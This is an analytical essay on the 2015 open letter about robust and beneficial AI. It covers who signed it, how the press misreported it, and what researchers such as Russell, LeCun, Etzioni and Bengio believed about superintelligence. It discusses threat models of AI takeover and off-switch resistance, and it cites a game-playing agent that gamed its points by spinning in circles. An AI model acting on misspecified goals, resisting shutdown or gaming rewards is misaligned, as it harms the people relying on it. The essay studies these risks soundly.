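Another difficulty is that many people signed before the research agenda was final. More than 4,000 had signed by 18 January. The drafters last updated the January version five days later, then revised it again for AAAI's journal, AI Magazine. The early signatories could not have read the journal version's new conclusion, in which Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI", which critics had applied to their agenda, and said that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial.

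A signature is therefore good evidence that the signer agreed with the research claim and thought some of the listed topics were worth studying. If the signer had read the long-term half of the attachment, the signature may also show that they did not find it too disreputable to be associated with. There is no count of how many signers opened the attachment.

### What the people behind the letter wanted from it

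Selman, who contributed to both documents, told Popular Science that the purpose was to calm the hysteria journalists were stirring up and to raise near-term concerns, such as a mortgage company's learning system that might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He wanted to make sure that systems with high-level goals do not achieve them "by something dramatically different than you could anticipate". The vacuum cleaner example shows the same fault, which in a far more powerful system would be the problem Bostrom describes. Selman and Bostrom differed mainly over how capable they expected such systems to become, and how soon.

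Selman hoped the letter would make the public less preoccupied with superintelligence, while Dewey hoped the initiative would make research on its dangers more respectable. In the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015), Dewey said it was "very exciting" to see the kind of research that Bostrom's institute had been "pushing for so hard" win more attention and acceptance in the AI community. He named *Superintelligence* as part of that effort. The two hopes were compatible, but a newspaper reader would have had trouble telling from the letter that its supporters held both.

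In February 2015, Bloomberg reported that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who considered superintelligent AI a serious threat to human existence and people such as Etzioni, who felt that one-sided coverage was casting doubt on the field. Because the letter was meant for both groups, it had to leave out the size of the danger, on which they disagreed.

The letter's omission of superintelligence is therefore poor evidence that its drafters thought the subject unimportant. Russell and Tegmark had joined Hawking's public warning only eight months earlier. For the same reason, Etzioni and Bostrom both signing does not show that either had moved closer to the other's view.

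The Popular Science writer shared FLI co-founder Krakovna's alarm at the press's focus on superintelligence. He added that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority". He may have been right, but he gave no count, and the letter could not provide one because it was designed for both those researchers and less concerned ones.

### From 70 names to 11,251

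On the day of publication, the Cambridge centre CSER, which had helped to organise the conference, reported over 70 signatories in its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The notice described them as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers", although they included Hawking and Musk. A day later, the news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported "hundreds" of leading scientists and entrepreneurs. Within a week of the letter's release, the trade magazine CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000 signatories. By 18 January the total was above 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015).

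Signatures then came in more slowly. AI Magazine reprinted the letter in its winter issue as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and gave the total as nearly 7,000. Russell and colleagues reported over 8,000 by February 2016. FLI's page now shows 11,251, though a line further down still gives the older figure of over 8,000. The page also dates the letter to 28 October 2015, more than nine months after its release.

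The growing total is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, because the later signatories were a much broader group. The editor of AI Magazine noted that "many AAAI Fellows" had signed, which is significant because the society gives that title to distinguished members. But the editor also listed signatories' self-reported occupations, which included journalists, teachers, students, artists, futurists, filmmakers and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists and engineers. The note gives no figure for any of these groups, so it doesn't show how many of the 7,000 signatories worked in AI.

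The magazine also printed 112 names as the earliest signatories, and this short list is more informative than the total. It includes the president and several former presidents of AAAI, the three founders of DeepMind, and the heads of research groups at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Nearly all of the first 35 people worked in AI. After them come businesspeople such as Musk and Steve Wozniak of Apple, academics from other fields, and staff of the institutes that studied the risks of advanced AI. Someone evidently arranged the list to put the field's leaders first. The editor stated that the names were in order, but it can hardly be the order of signing, because Tegmark, whom the letter names as its contact, comes about a hundredth. FLI's page gives most of the same people in much the same order, under the heading "Prominent Signatories".

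The Future of Life Institute (FLI) checks whether the people named really signed, but its checks aren't meant to distinguish AI researchers from other signatories, such as filmmakers. FLI says it confirms each signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It marks a name as "verified" only after a further step, such as contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. This is the current procedure, and FLI may have done less in 2015, when volunteers ran the process.

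### The headlines

Many people will have learned of the letter from the news, and some of the coverage misdescribed it. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), a story on the technology site CNET, began with experts working to prevent the worst "when -- not if -- machines become smarter than people". Statt called the letter a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control. The signatories had pledged nothing, and the letter contains no prediction that machines will become smarter than people.

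The BBC News headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was even less accurate, since the signatories had asked for more research and had not asked for limits on any of it. The story itself was more accurate, reporting the "broad consensus" correctly and mentioning the hoped-for cures for disease and poverty. But it ended with Hawking's warnings from December about the end of the human race, which a hurried reader could easily attribute to everyone who had signed.

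The Popular Science writer called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and accused many journalists of lying. He was right about the headline, but the accusation of lying goes too far, because several of the errors look like the result of confusing the letter with its attachment or with earlier remarks by its most famous signatories. AFP, whose headline was sober, reported that the letter itself raised the prospect of losing control of AI systems, but that concern is in the attachment. Statt's phrase about human control also has a basis in the attachment, though not in the sentences he quoted.

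Other reports also mixed alarm and accuracy. Gizmodo's headline, *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, was ominous, but the reporter explained that nobody was calling for a ban on AI research and disclosed that he had signed the letter himself. The CIO article had a subheading about AI "developing beyond human control", but it went through the attachment's questions about weapons, liability and verification one by one. The University of Washington, which employed two signatories, published one of the few headlines that matched the letter, *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015).

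The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons, also found support for its cause in the letter. It welcomed the attachment's questions about such weapons and complained that few journalists had reviewed the attachment seriously.

The coverage may also have led some later signatories to believe they were signing a warning about superintelligence, although the letter was a request for research. About 7,000 of the 11,251 signatures came after 18 January, when the alarming headlines were already a week old.

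### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January, four days after the letter appeared, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, citing the letter as his reason. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) reports that Musk said he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

The letter did little to change Musk's views, since he had been warning about AI since the previous August. He had signed it himself and sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. The letter let him present his gift as support for the experts' opinion. His summary was accurate if "AI safety" meant what Weber meant by it. But in his video announcement he spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation never recovers, and the researchers he cited had not signed anything that described such scenarios.

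Musk's gift embarrassed the Popular Science writer, who had just called the letter "a pretty bloodless affair" and told his readers that FLI wanted the question of runaway AI explored without particular urgency. He added an update admitting that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps had underestimated how panicked Musk was. The update corrected only his account of the organisers and their donor. He was still right about what the letter said, and that signing it did not mean a researcher feared superintelligence.

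Headlines about the gift, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), were no less alarming than those about the letter. The gift's terms were closer to the letter's recommendation than the headlines were. According to CSER (2015), most of the money would pay for technical AI research and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI invited proposals from anyone in universities, industry or elsewhere.

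Some of the money went to a subject the letter had left out, the prospect of machines smarter than humans. In July, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million FLI grant, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy, to Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre. The university expected the grant to make Bostrom's institute the world's largest working on technical and policy responses to that prospect.

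## What prominent signatories said in their own words

The letter did not say how large the danger was, so its signatories' views on that have to be found in what they said elsewhere. Selective quotation could easily support either side, because Russell expressed alarm and Etzioni was irritated by such alarm. It is fairer to take the names in an order that someone else chose. AI Magazine's list of early signatories opens with sixteen people who worked in AI, from Russell to Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM.

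### The first sixteen names

All sixteen accepted the research claim by signing the letter. The table gives their positions on the other three claims where their statements from 2014 to 2016 show them. "Not checked" means that the person's statements from those years have not been examined, so they may have addressed the claim.

| Signatory | Date of statement | Possibility claim | Danger claim | Urgency claim |
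|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | May 2014, November 2016 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Tom Dietterich | April 2014, on the field's concern only | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Eric Horvitz | January 2015 | Unclear | Does not expect loss of control | Wants the question studied |
| Bart Selman | January 2015 | Partly doubtful | "Not that big of a worry" | Work for a few people |
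| Francesca Rossi | Not checked | | | |
| Demis Hassabis | Not checked | | | |
| Shane Legg | Not checked | | | |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Not checked | | | |
| Dileep George | January 2016 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Scott Phoenix | Early 2015 | Unclear | Unclear | His company did no work on it |
| Yann LeCun | 2014 to 2016 | Accepts | "Extremely unlikely" | Rejects |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not checked | | | |
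| Yoshua Bengio | March 2015 | Unclear | Criticises claims of "extreme danger" | Unclear |
| Peter Norvig | Not checked | | | |
| Oren Etzioni | December 2014 to November 2016 | Accepts for the distant future | Plays down | Rejects |
| Guruduth Banavar | Not checked | | | |

Eight of these sixteen signatories have an entry that bears on their own position, and only Russell plainly accepted the danger claim. These eight are a poor basis for estimating what proportion of signatories were worried. LeCun, Bengio, George and Phoenix are easy to find on the subject partly because Popular Science interviewed all four for its articles against the panic. The other eight include the three founders of DeepMind. According to Slate Star Codex, the founders made an AI ethics board one of their conditions for joining Google, so this group may well contain more people who were worried. The signatures are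 consistent with nine of the sixteen accepting the danger claim, if the other eight all agreed with Russell, or with perhaps only one, if none did.

Phoenix's entry describes his company's actions rather than his beliefs. Popular Science asked him how much time and money Vicarious, the AI company he founded with George, spent on guarding against superintelligence. The journalist summarized his reply as saying that Vicarious wasn't doing anything about it. Musk, who had invested in Vicarious, had written that the leading AI companies "have taken great steps to ensure safety". He either meant other companies or overstated Vicarious's efforts.

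### What George thought he had signed

Unlike most signatories, George wrote down what he thought the letter was about. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’*, George (2016) said that Vicarious had contributed to an open letter and a research document on work that could help "along the path toward human-level AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.) His two examples were legal frameworks for driverless cars and algorithms for verification. He did not mention loss of control. He also called the apocalyptic scenarios in the media "a hyperbolic misrepresentation of actual risks".

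George did have an argument that addressed the right concern. He imagined a robot that is told to dry up some spilled water and goes on to dry up the oceans, a variation on Bostrom's paperclip machine. He thought it "very, very unlikely" that a robot could be clever enough to find a way to dry the oceans but not clever enough to see why that would be a problem.

The argument is weakest where it moves from seeing a problem to caring about it. A tax adviser may know exactly what the legislators intended and still use the loophole, because her client pays her to cut the bill. Bostrom's machine could likewise understand that people would object, yet carry on because nobody made their objections part of its goal.

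George had a possible answer to this. He wrote that researchers must get computers to act "according to common sense and expectation" before they reach even the first level of real AI. On that view, nobody will ever have a machine that is both generally capable and disastrously literal. There is some evidence that narrow systems can be capable without having common sense. The New York Times describes a program that OpenAI trained to collect points in a boat-racing game. It collected them by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. But the program could only play that game, so George could fairly say that it didn't test his prediction about general intelligence.

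### LeCun and the missing brakes

On 19 November 2014, less than eight weeks before the letter appeared, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had Musk to dinner at his home so that the Facebook side could try to talk him out of his fears. According to LeCun, who was there and described the dinner to The New York Times, Musk would not change his mind and said, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." LeCun and Musk both later signed the letter.

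In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun said that people would eventually build machines that rival human intelligence, but that he didn't really believe in the singularity. He gave a mathematical reason. If progress x grows at a rate kx, with k constant, it is exponential. If there is a ceiling L, the rate is more like kx(1 − x/L), and progress follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. When x is at 1% of the ceiling, the sigmoid rises at 99% of the exponential rate, so people living through that stage can't tell which curve they are on. At half the ceiling it rises at half the exponential rate, and at the ceiling growth stops. LeCun added that a singularity requires growth faster than exponential, with the curve rising without limit at a finite date. He thought futurists left out the friction that flattens real curves.

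This is a good reason to doubt endless acceleration, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger claim. That claim requires only that the ceiling be well above human ability, and LeCun did not say where the ceiling was.

His doubts about the danger became firmer over time. Answering readers' questions on Reddit in 2014, he wrote that machines intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence were still very far off, but that this was a problem "we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. In its March 2015 issue, Popular Science reported his view that human-level AI was a difficult, if not hopeless, goal, which made superintelligence moot for the foreseeable future. The words are the magazine's, and "hopeless" fits badly with what he had told Piatetsky a year earlier. In February 2016 he wrote on Facebook that an "AI Apocalypse" was extremely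 unlikely and in any case several decades away. He could therefore be quoted accurately in a list of concerned researchers, using the Reddit answer, or in a list of sceptics, using the Facebook post.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, reprinted the Facebook post. LeCun argued there that robots could take over the world only after "many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He made the same point a few months later in answers on Quora, reported in City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*. He said a catastrophe was not impossible, but "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He noted that others believed people would have to be very smart to prevent it.

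LeCun and Russell agreed that a powerful system with a badly chosen goal and no off switch would be dangerous. They disagreed mainly about whether engineers would avoid building one. LeCun thought competent engineers would avoid it as a matter of course, while Russell thought they might not know how.

Muehlhauser answered LeCun with a passage in which Russell explains the reason. If a system is optimising a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values when that helps with the k. For example, if a program divides a lorry driver's 24-hour day between driving and rest, and its objective counts only the distance driven, it will set rest to zero. Nobody has to intend harm to the driver for this to happen, because forgetting to include rest in the objective is enough. The designers of a system that acts on the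 whole world could forget far more variables.

LeCun could reply that a sensible engineer would notice the exhausted driver and add a limit on hours, as engineers do with such faults. The disagreement is then about whether engineers would get the chance to fix the first serious fault. Russell thought that a highly capable decision-maker with access to the internet could have an irreversible effect on humanity. LeCun expected the engineers to have put the brakes in already. Yet the research document attached to the letter he had signed lists the off switch among the unsolved problems, so it evidently does not treat such brakes as standard.

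LeCun's second argument was that if someone built a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised one solely to destroy it. The specialist would win, he argued, because it could devote everything to that aim. In February 2016 LeCun marked the post containing this idea as not really serious, so Muehlhauser ignored it. LeCun offered the idea again on Quora, comparing the specialist to a shark or a virus that kills a more intelligent human. The argument assumes that both systems have the same computing power. In Bostrom's scenario, the first system gets hold of resources before anyone can match it, so the assumption excludes most of what worried Bostrom.

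LeCun's forecasts about timing deserved no special trust either. According to The New York Times, he said a machine able to beat a professional at the board game Go was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later, in January 2016, DeepMind unveiled one. One wrong guess about a game is weak evidence about superintelligence, but his case against urgency depended partly on having plenty of warning.

### Etzioni, before and after signing

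Etzioni attacked the fears in print about a month before the letter appeared. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) includes extracts from his essay. He wrote that the dystopian vision of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". He found an AI that pursued its own aims as implausible as a calculator that chose its own sums. He pointed out that programs of the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test, and warned that unjustified fears might lead people to constrain a technology that could save lives.

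His signature is consistent with his essay because the letter did not address what he was angry about. It contained no request to constrain AI, and his view that current software can't read a school textbook gave him good reason to want more robust software.

The calculator comparison falls short as an answer to Bostrom because the paperclip machine has no purposes of its own and pursues the goal that people gave it. Open Philanthropy's staff made a similar but better argument than Etzioni's when they listed their own doubts. Losing control of an AI would seem to require that it work as an agent, which identifies possible actions, predicts their consequences, scores them and picks the best. A system that only analyses scientific papers and proposes experiments does none of this in the wider world. The staff thought it plausible that people would build powerful tools of that kind before they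 built powerful agents, and that the tools would change the situation a great deal. Etzioni was right that intelligence and agency are separable, but in the extracts he did not address whether companies would choose to keep them separate.

A year later, Etzioni conceded more to Bostrom than his essay had suggested. He told The New Yorker that the field must one day confront profound philosophical questions, which he had explored decades earlier before deciding they were too remote to think about productively. A participant in an online discussion of his views, *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, recalled that he had co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, though it was not about superintelligence. Etzioni had once appeared at the same event as Bostrom, where he gave what he called "a little counterpoint". He thought much of the disagreement was about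 time scale. He said nobody responsible expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen in a million years. He did not rule out being wrong about the rate of progress, saying, "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence."

Etzioni accepted the possibility claim, at least over a very long period, and mainly disputed the urgency. It was therefore natural for him to ask only when superintelligence would arrive in his 2016 survey. The survey also led to an open dispute between Russell and Etzioni, the first and fifteenth signatories of the letter. Russell and Dafoe accused Etzioni of misconstruing Russell's answer. They also attacked his complaint that prophets of doom ignore AI's benefits, writing that an engineer who studies how a nuclear power station might melt down is not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

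Etzioni's reply was conciliatory. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that "time will tell" about the rest. But his view had changed little by March 2018, when he told an audience in Palm Springs that those who took Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers. He called the idea that people should start worrying about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. He knew of at least one eminent exception, Russell, with whom he had argued in public sixteen months before.

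### Horvitz and a forecast that includes the precautions

About two weeks after the letter came out, Horvitz said in a video marking an AAAI prize that he did not think people would lose control of AI. The BBC reported the remark under a strong headline, *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. In his next sentence, which matters more than the headline, he said he expected people to be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems", with great benefits as a result.

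This forecast assumes that people will take precautions. Someone can be confident that a catastrophe won't happen because they expect everyone to take care, and still think that the care is essential. For example, they might put the chance at one in ten if nobody takes care and one in a thousand if everyone does. Horvitz gave no figures, so he may instead have thought both chances negligible. But he had also used the word "proactive" when he explained to The New Yorker why he had convened the 2009 panel. Even if people thought the scenarios "crazy or low-probability", he wanted to know whether the field could be proactive in case there was some poor outcome for humanity.

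He also headed a Microsoft laboratory that, by his account, gave over a quarter of its attention and resources to AI. He predicted that AI would be the next great area of competition among the large technology companies, and Microsoft already had a competing product, the voice assistant Cortana. This gave him a reason to reassure people, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, since his interest in the long-term question began years before Cortana existed.

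### Bengio, and what a changed mind shows

Readers in 2015 gave particular weight to the three pioneers of deep learning. A blogger's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015) rightly described the letter as neither alarmist nor reactionary. The post noted that experts had signed it, listed LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, and asked, "Need I continue?" The names show that the letter was respectable but don't help establish whether its signatories feared superintelligence, as Bengio's case best illustrates.

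Two months after the letter, Popular Science printed Bengio's remarks about the "crazy people" who believed claims of extreme danger. He said people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering that is happening". The magazine was collecting interviews by January, so he probably said this within weeks of signing. Hawking, who had made one of those claims in December, had signed the same letter. Bengio objected to the effect of such statements on the public, and did not say that there was no danger. His interviewer noted that he addressed the present without "slamming the door on the future unknown". Still, his remarks gave readers in March 2015 no reason to list him among worried researchers.

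Bengio has since become one of the most worried. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he felt "desperate" about AI three years earlier, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He said he began to understand around then that very powerful AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control over superintelligent systems.

If Bengio's memory is right, he signed the 2015 letter about eight years before he took the danger seriously. His recollection is better evidence of what his signature meant than the letter's wording, because he is the one who signed it and his recollection agrees with what he said at the time. Anyone who now cites the letter as an early warning from Bengio is therefore crediting him with a view he says he did not yet hold.

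Bengio also attributes his earlier calm to what psychologists call motivated cognition, reasoning steered by a person's wishes. People do not even "allow certain thoughts to arise if they threaten who we think we are", he told Goldman. He was discussing the heads of AI companies, who like to see their work as beneficial, and added that he had seen his own research the same way until he thought about whether his children would have a future.

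If one of the field's leaders was protecting his picture of himself, other sceptics of 2015 may have been doing the same, and their reassurance deserves less weight than their expertise would suggest. But it is too easy to explain any opposing view this way. In the online discussion of Etzioni, a commenter said his view "must be motivated cognition", and the only evidence he offered was that a smart person held it. People whose income and standing came from studying the danger had motives too. And a leader who has changed his mind is not impartial about why he held his earlier view.

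A simpler possibility is that Bengio changed his mind because the evidence changed. In 2015, programs could label photographs and play simple video games. By early 2023, they could hold a conversation on almost any subject. A researcher who thought rapid progress unlikely in 2015 and much more likely in 2023 might have reasoned well both times. If so, his change of mind is strong evidence about the danger after 2022 but very weak evidence that he was wrong to be calm before.

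His views have since moved again. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of his work at LawZero, the non-profit he launched in 2025. He wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world, have no goals of its own, and could act as a check on systems that do. He was confident that this could work within a reasonable number of years, but admitted that few people who study catastrophic risk agree. He had not gone back to the position of 2015, because he still accepted both the danger claim and the urgency claim, expecting that misaligned AI could cause "terrible problems" if the solution came too late.

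Hinton's case is less clear. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and when CBS asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable." Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* contrasts him with LeCun, who thought that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence but that fears of a takeover were exaggerated. Goldman also writes that Hinton grew more concerned after ChatGPT appeared. He may already have been somewhat concerned before then, and without a statement from around 2015 nobody can say how much his view changed.

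LeCun's view hardly changed. LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that makes living things want to dominate others. The off-switch problem in the letter's research document is a reason to doubt that lacking this instinct is enough to make AI safe, because the problem arises for any machine with a task to finish, whether or not it has instincts. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called existential fears "preposterous" and compared those who hold them to an "apocalyptic cult". In January 2026, Goldman reported his view that today's systems pose no catastrophic risk. This is a more limited claim, but it may only be a shorter summary of the same opinion. According to LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he has left Meta (formerly Facebook) and is executive chairman of a new company, Advanced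 Machine Intelligence Labs.

The three researchers' names appear next to each other on the 2015 list, under the same fifteen sentences. Eight years later, two of them feared a catastrophe and the third ridiculed the idea. In 2015, nobody could have predicted from the letter which of them would take which side, and what Bengio told the press would have led to the wrong guess about him.

### Open Philanthropy's dilemma

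In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they were uncertain how far the letter's signatories saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. They argued that if the signatories did mean to support such research, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If the signatories did not, the staff thought that signing without any public disclaimer indicated "a general lack of engagement with this question". This was also a reason to err on the side of concern, because the people best placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so.

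The first half is true of some signatories. Russell meant to support work on loss of control, and Horvitz had made it a topic of his hundred-year study at Stanford. But Russell had published his warning eight months before the letter, so Open Philanthropy could have known his view without his signature. The signatures that would add information are those of people who had never spoken about the danger and signed to support work on it. According to Alexander's list, Russell said he was meeting senior researchers of this kind in private. Their signatures can't be distinguished from that of George, who thought he was supporting legal frameworks and verification.

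The second half depends on the signatories' silence, but several of them had spoken about the issue. Etzioni had published his objections a month before the letter and had debated Bostrom in person. LeCun had discussed the danger on Reddit and with Musk over dinner. George also set out his objection, in an article that mentioned the letter, but the article appeared after Open Philanthropy had written its review. None of them attached a disclaimer to his signature, but the letter contained so little about superintelligence that they had little reason to.

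Only some of these men's objections miss the real argument, though Open Philanthropy's staff could argue that all of them do. The staff agreed with Russell that many critics attacked scenarios about conscious machines with negative emotions and ignored the risk of a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. LeCun's malevolent robots and Etzioni's self-willed calculator fit that description. But George's ocean-drying robot and LeCun's claim that competent engineers would build in safeguards do address the risk of a badly specified goal, even if both objections are brief and open to dispute.

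The form of the reasoning is also a problem, because two opposite discoveries can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose the staff put the risk of catastrophe at 5% after seeing the letter, and thought it equally likely that the signatories did or did not mean to support work on loss of control. If learning that the signatories did would raise the estimate to 8%, learning that they did not would have to lower it to 2%, because the two must average 5%. If both answers would have raised the estimate, the staff should have raised it before they knew the answer.

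The dilemma is easier to understand when compared with a third possibility, that the experts had studied the danger carefully and found good reasons to dismiss it. Both of the staff's alternatives are less reassuring than that. Even so, a lack of engagement does not make the danger any greater. If an electrician signs off a house without looking at the wiring, the wiring is no worse than before, but the buyer has lost a reason to trust it and would be sensible to pay for another inspection. Open Philanthropy was in a similar position, deciding whether to fund a closer look at the danger. Its staff had also looked for sceptical arguments and had not found any they considered strong. That judgement supported their decision far better than the signatures did, and a reader who finds George's or LeCun's objections stronger than the staff did has no reason to be swayed by the dilemma.

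## The lists of quoted researchers, name by name

In 2015, journalists and bloggers who wanted to show what AI researchers thought mostly quoted a handful of them. Between January and May they published at least three lists of sceptics, and Scott Alexander replied in late May with a list of researchers on the other side. The list-makers decided whom to include and which quotes to print, whereas the open letter's signatories had chosen to sign it.

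### Three lists of sceptics, seven people

At the end of January, after Gates had voiced his concern on Reddit, Sofge published answers in Popular Science from LeCun, Bengio, and the two founders of Vicarious, George and Phoenix. He asked researchers who worked on machine learning and deep learning because he reasoned that people who talk about machines matching human intelligence usually have those fields in mind. He had contacted them for a printed article, and he ran their answers at length with "little to no editing or cherry-picking".

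The short printed version, in the March issue of Popular Science, quoted or paraphrased three of the four. It said that few people who work in AI were particularly worried about runaway superintelligence. George made the most sweeping remark, that the field was a long way from building "anything that could be a concern to the general public".

Naam's list followed in May on Marginal Revolution and included Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. He took LeCun's words from Sofge's article. The three lists contain eleven names but only seven people, because LeCun is on all three and George and Bengio are each on two. Five of the seven, all except Littman and Ng, are also among the first sixteen signatories in AI Magazine. Anyone who treated the letter as evidence of worry and these lists as evidence of calm would have counted those five on both sides.

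Littman disagreed with George about present dangers. In the passage Naam quoted, Littman mentions trading programs that might crash the economy and power grids that might overreact to fluctuations and black out large areas. He wanted such worries to be central to AI development. His scepticism was about superintelligence, and Naam's excerpt leaves out his reasons for it.

### The argument missing from Naam's excerpt

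In the full essay, Littman (2015) agreed with Bostrom that computers and software were improving faster and faster. He mainly criticized the next step, the intelligence explosion, which he said "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence".

Some of his reasons were physical. A program that designs a faster chip still needs somebody to make it, and production costs had been rising exponentially along with chip speeds. Quantum physics also limits how fast a transistor can work.

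His other reason came from the theory of computation. He wrote that most of the problems people associate with human intelligence are "NP-complete". Nobody has a fast method that always solves such problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Planning a delivery route is a familiar example. Twenty stops can be put in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, and a computer that tried a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. With one more stop it would need about 1,600 years. There are cleverer methods, but the exact ones known in 2015 also slowed down steeply as the number of stops grew.

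People plan routes anyway, because they accept a good route instead of insisting on the best one. Littman made the same point about human thought in general. People build a cartoonish model of the part of the world that interests them and see what happens in it, trading accuracy for speed.

This is a serious objection to the idea of a machine whose abilities grow without limit. It is weaker against a machine that is merely much better than people, since such a machine could accept approximate answers, as people do, and find better ones faster. Littman's example was also poor, because he presented factoring large numbers as NP-complete, which nobody had shown and most specialists doubted.

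Still, Littman plainly rejected the danger claim, calling a world in which superintelligent machines destroy humanity "purely science fiction". Naam left this out of his post and quoted only Littman's dismissal of computers that suddenly wake up, which Bostrom could have accepted. This made Littman look like weaker support for Naam's case than he was.

Littman also commented on the open letter, which many of his colleagues had signed. He thought they signed it to support avoiding potential pitfalls, and he complained that the press took a phrase about AI systems doing "what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be creating something uncontrollable. He did not say which colleagues, if any, he had asked, but his reading fits the letter's wording.

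### Alexander's rule and his helpers

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander described his post as "kind of a counter-list to Naam's". He complained that Naam had quoted the same "cherry-picked" researchers as every other such article and had not mentioned whether anyone disagreed. He wanted to name some researchers who did disagree, and then argue that the two sides were closer than competing lists would suggest.

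Unlike Naam, Alexander stated his criteria for including researchers. They had to be highly prestigious, either full professors at good universities with many well-cited papers or respected scientists at big companies. They also had to be involved in AI and machine learning and to have made several strong statements supporting a view about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

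The "and/or" in the rule joins two different views. A researcher who expects machines to overtake people within thirty years, and looks forward to it, qualifies for the list, as does one who fears that they will kill everybody. The first has accepted the possibility claim and added a date, but only the second has accepted the danger claim. The post's title mentions only risk, so a hurried reader would assume that everyone on the list was afraid.

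Alexander relaxed the rule further by adding that some of those listed had said only that the subject was "important and worthy of further study". Horvitz had said as much. The Week contrasted him with Gates, quoting his view that people would not lose control of AI. In a longer radio interview that Alexander quotes, Horvitz said he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity and that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified time and effort. Alexander discussed him as a supposed sceptic instead of listing him, although Horvitz was more explicit about the need for precautions than some of those he listed.

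Alexander also did not apply the test of prestige strictly. He described Steve Omohundro as a former professor who ran his own think tank, and Hans Moravec as a former professor who had founded a robotics company. Alan Turing and I. J. Good were dead. All four were distinguished, but none was a serving professor or a scientist at a big company, so a strict reading of the rule would have left eight names.

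At the end of the post Alexander thanked "some people from MIRI and FLI" for help and suggestions. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Muehlhauser was just leaving as director. Staff at both organisations knew the literature well and could have pointed Alexander to statements that would have taken him weeks to find. They also wanted the public to take the danger seriously, and had less reason to search for reassuring statements by the same researchers. Alexander's list was therefore not an independent check on what those organisations believed, although their help doesn't make any of the quotations false.

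FLI soon recommended Alexander's list. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called it a "comprehensive review of the opinions of prominent AI researchers" and did not mention that people from FLI had helped with it. The list was not comprehensive, because Alexander's rule excluded every prominent researcher who had not expressed the kind of view it required. Krakovna did reprint the rule in full, so a careful reader could see this.

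Alexander asked readers to tell him if they objected to a name or knew of an important one he had forgotten, so that he could change the list. The post drew 517 comments. A note at the end lists two additions he was considering, the computing pioneers Fredkin and Minsky, and no removals.

### The twelve names

The table shows the kind of source Alexander used for each person and that person's position on three of the four claims. The positions are based only on the words quoted in his post, so a blank does not mean that the person had no opinion.

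| Researcher | What Alexander quotes | Possibility claim | Danger claim | Urgency claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | His own writing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| David McAllester | A newspaper, his blog, another blogger's report | Accepts | Accepts | Expects a safe early period |
| Hans Moravec | Amazon's description of his book | Accepts | Welcomes being surpassed | |
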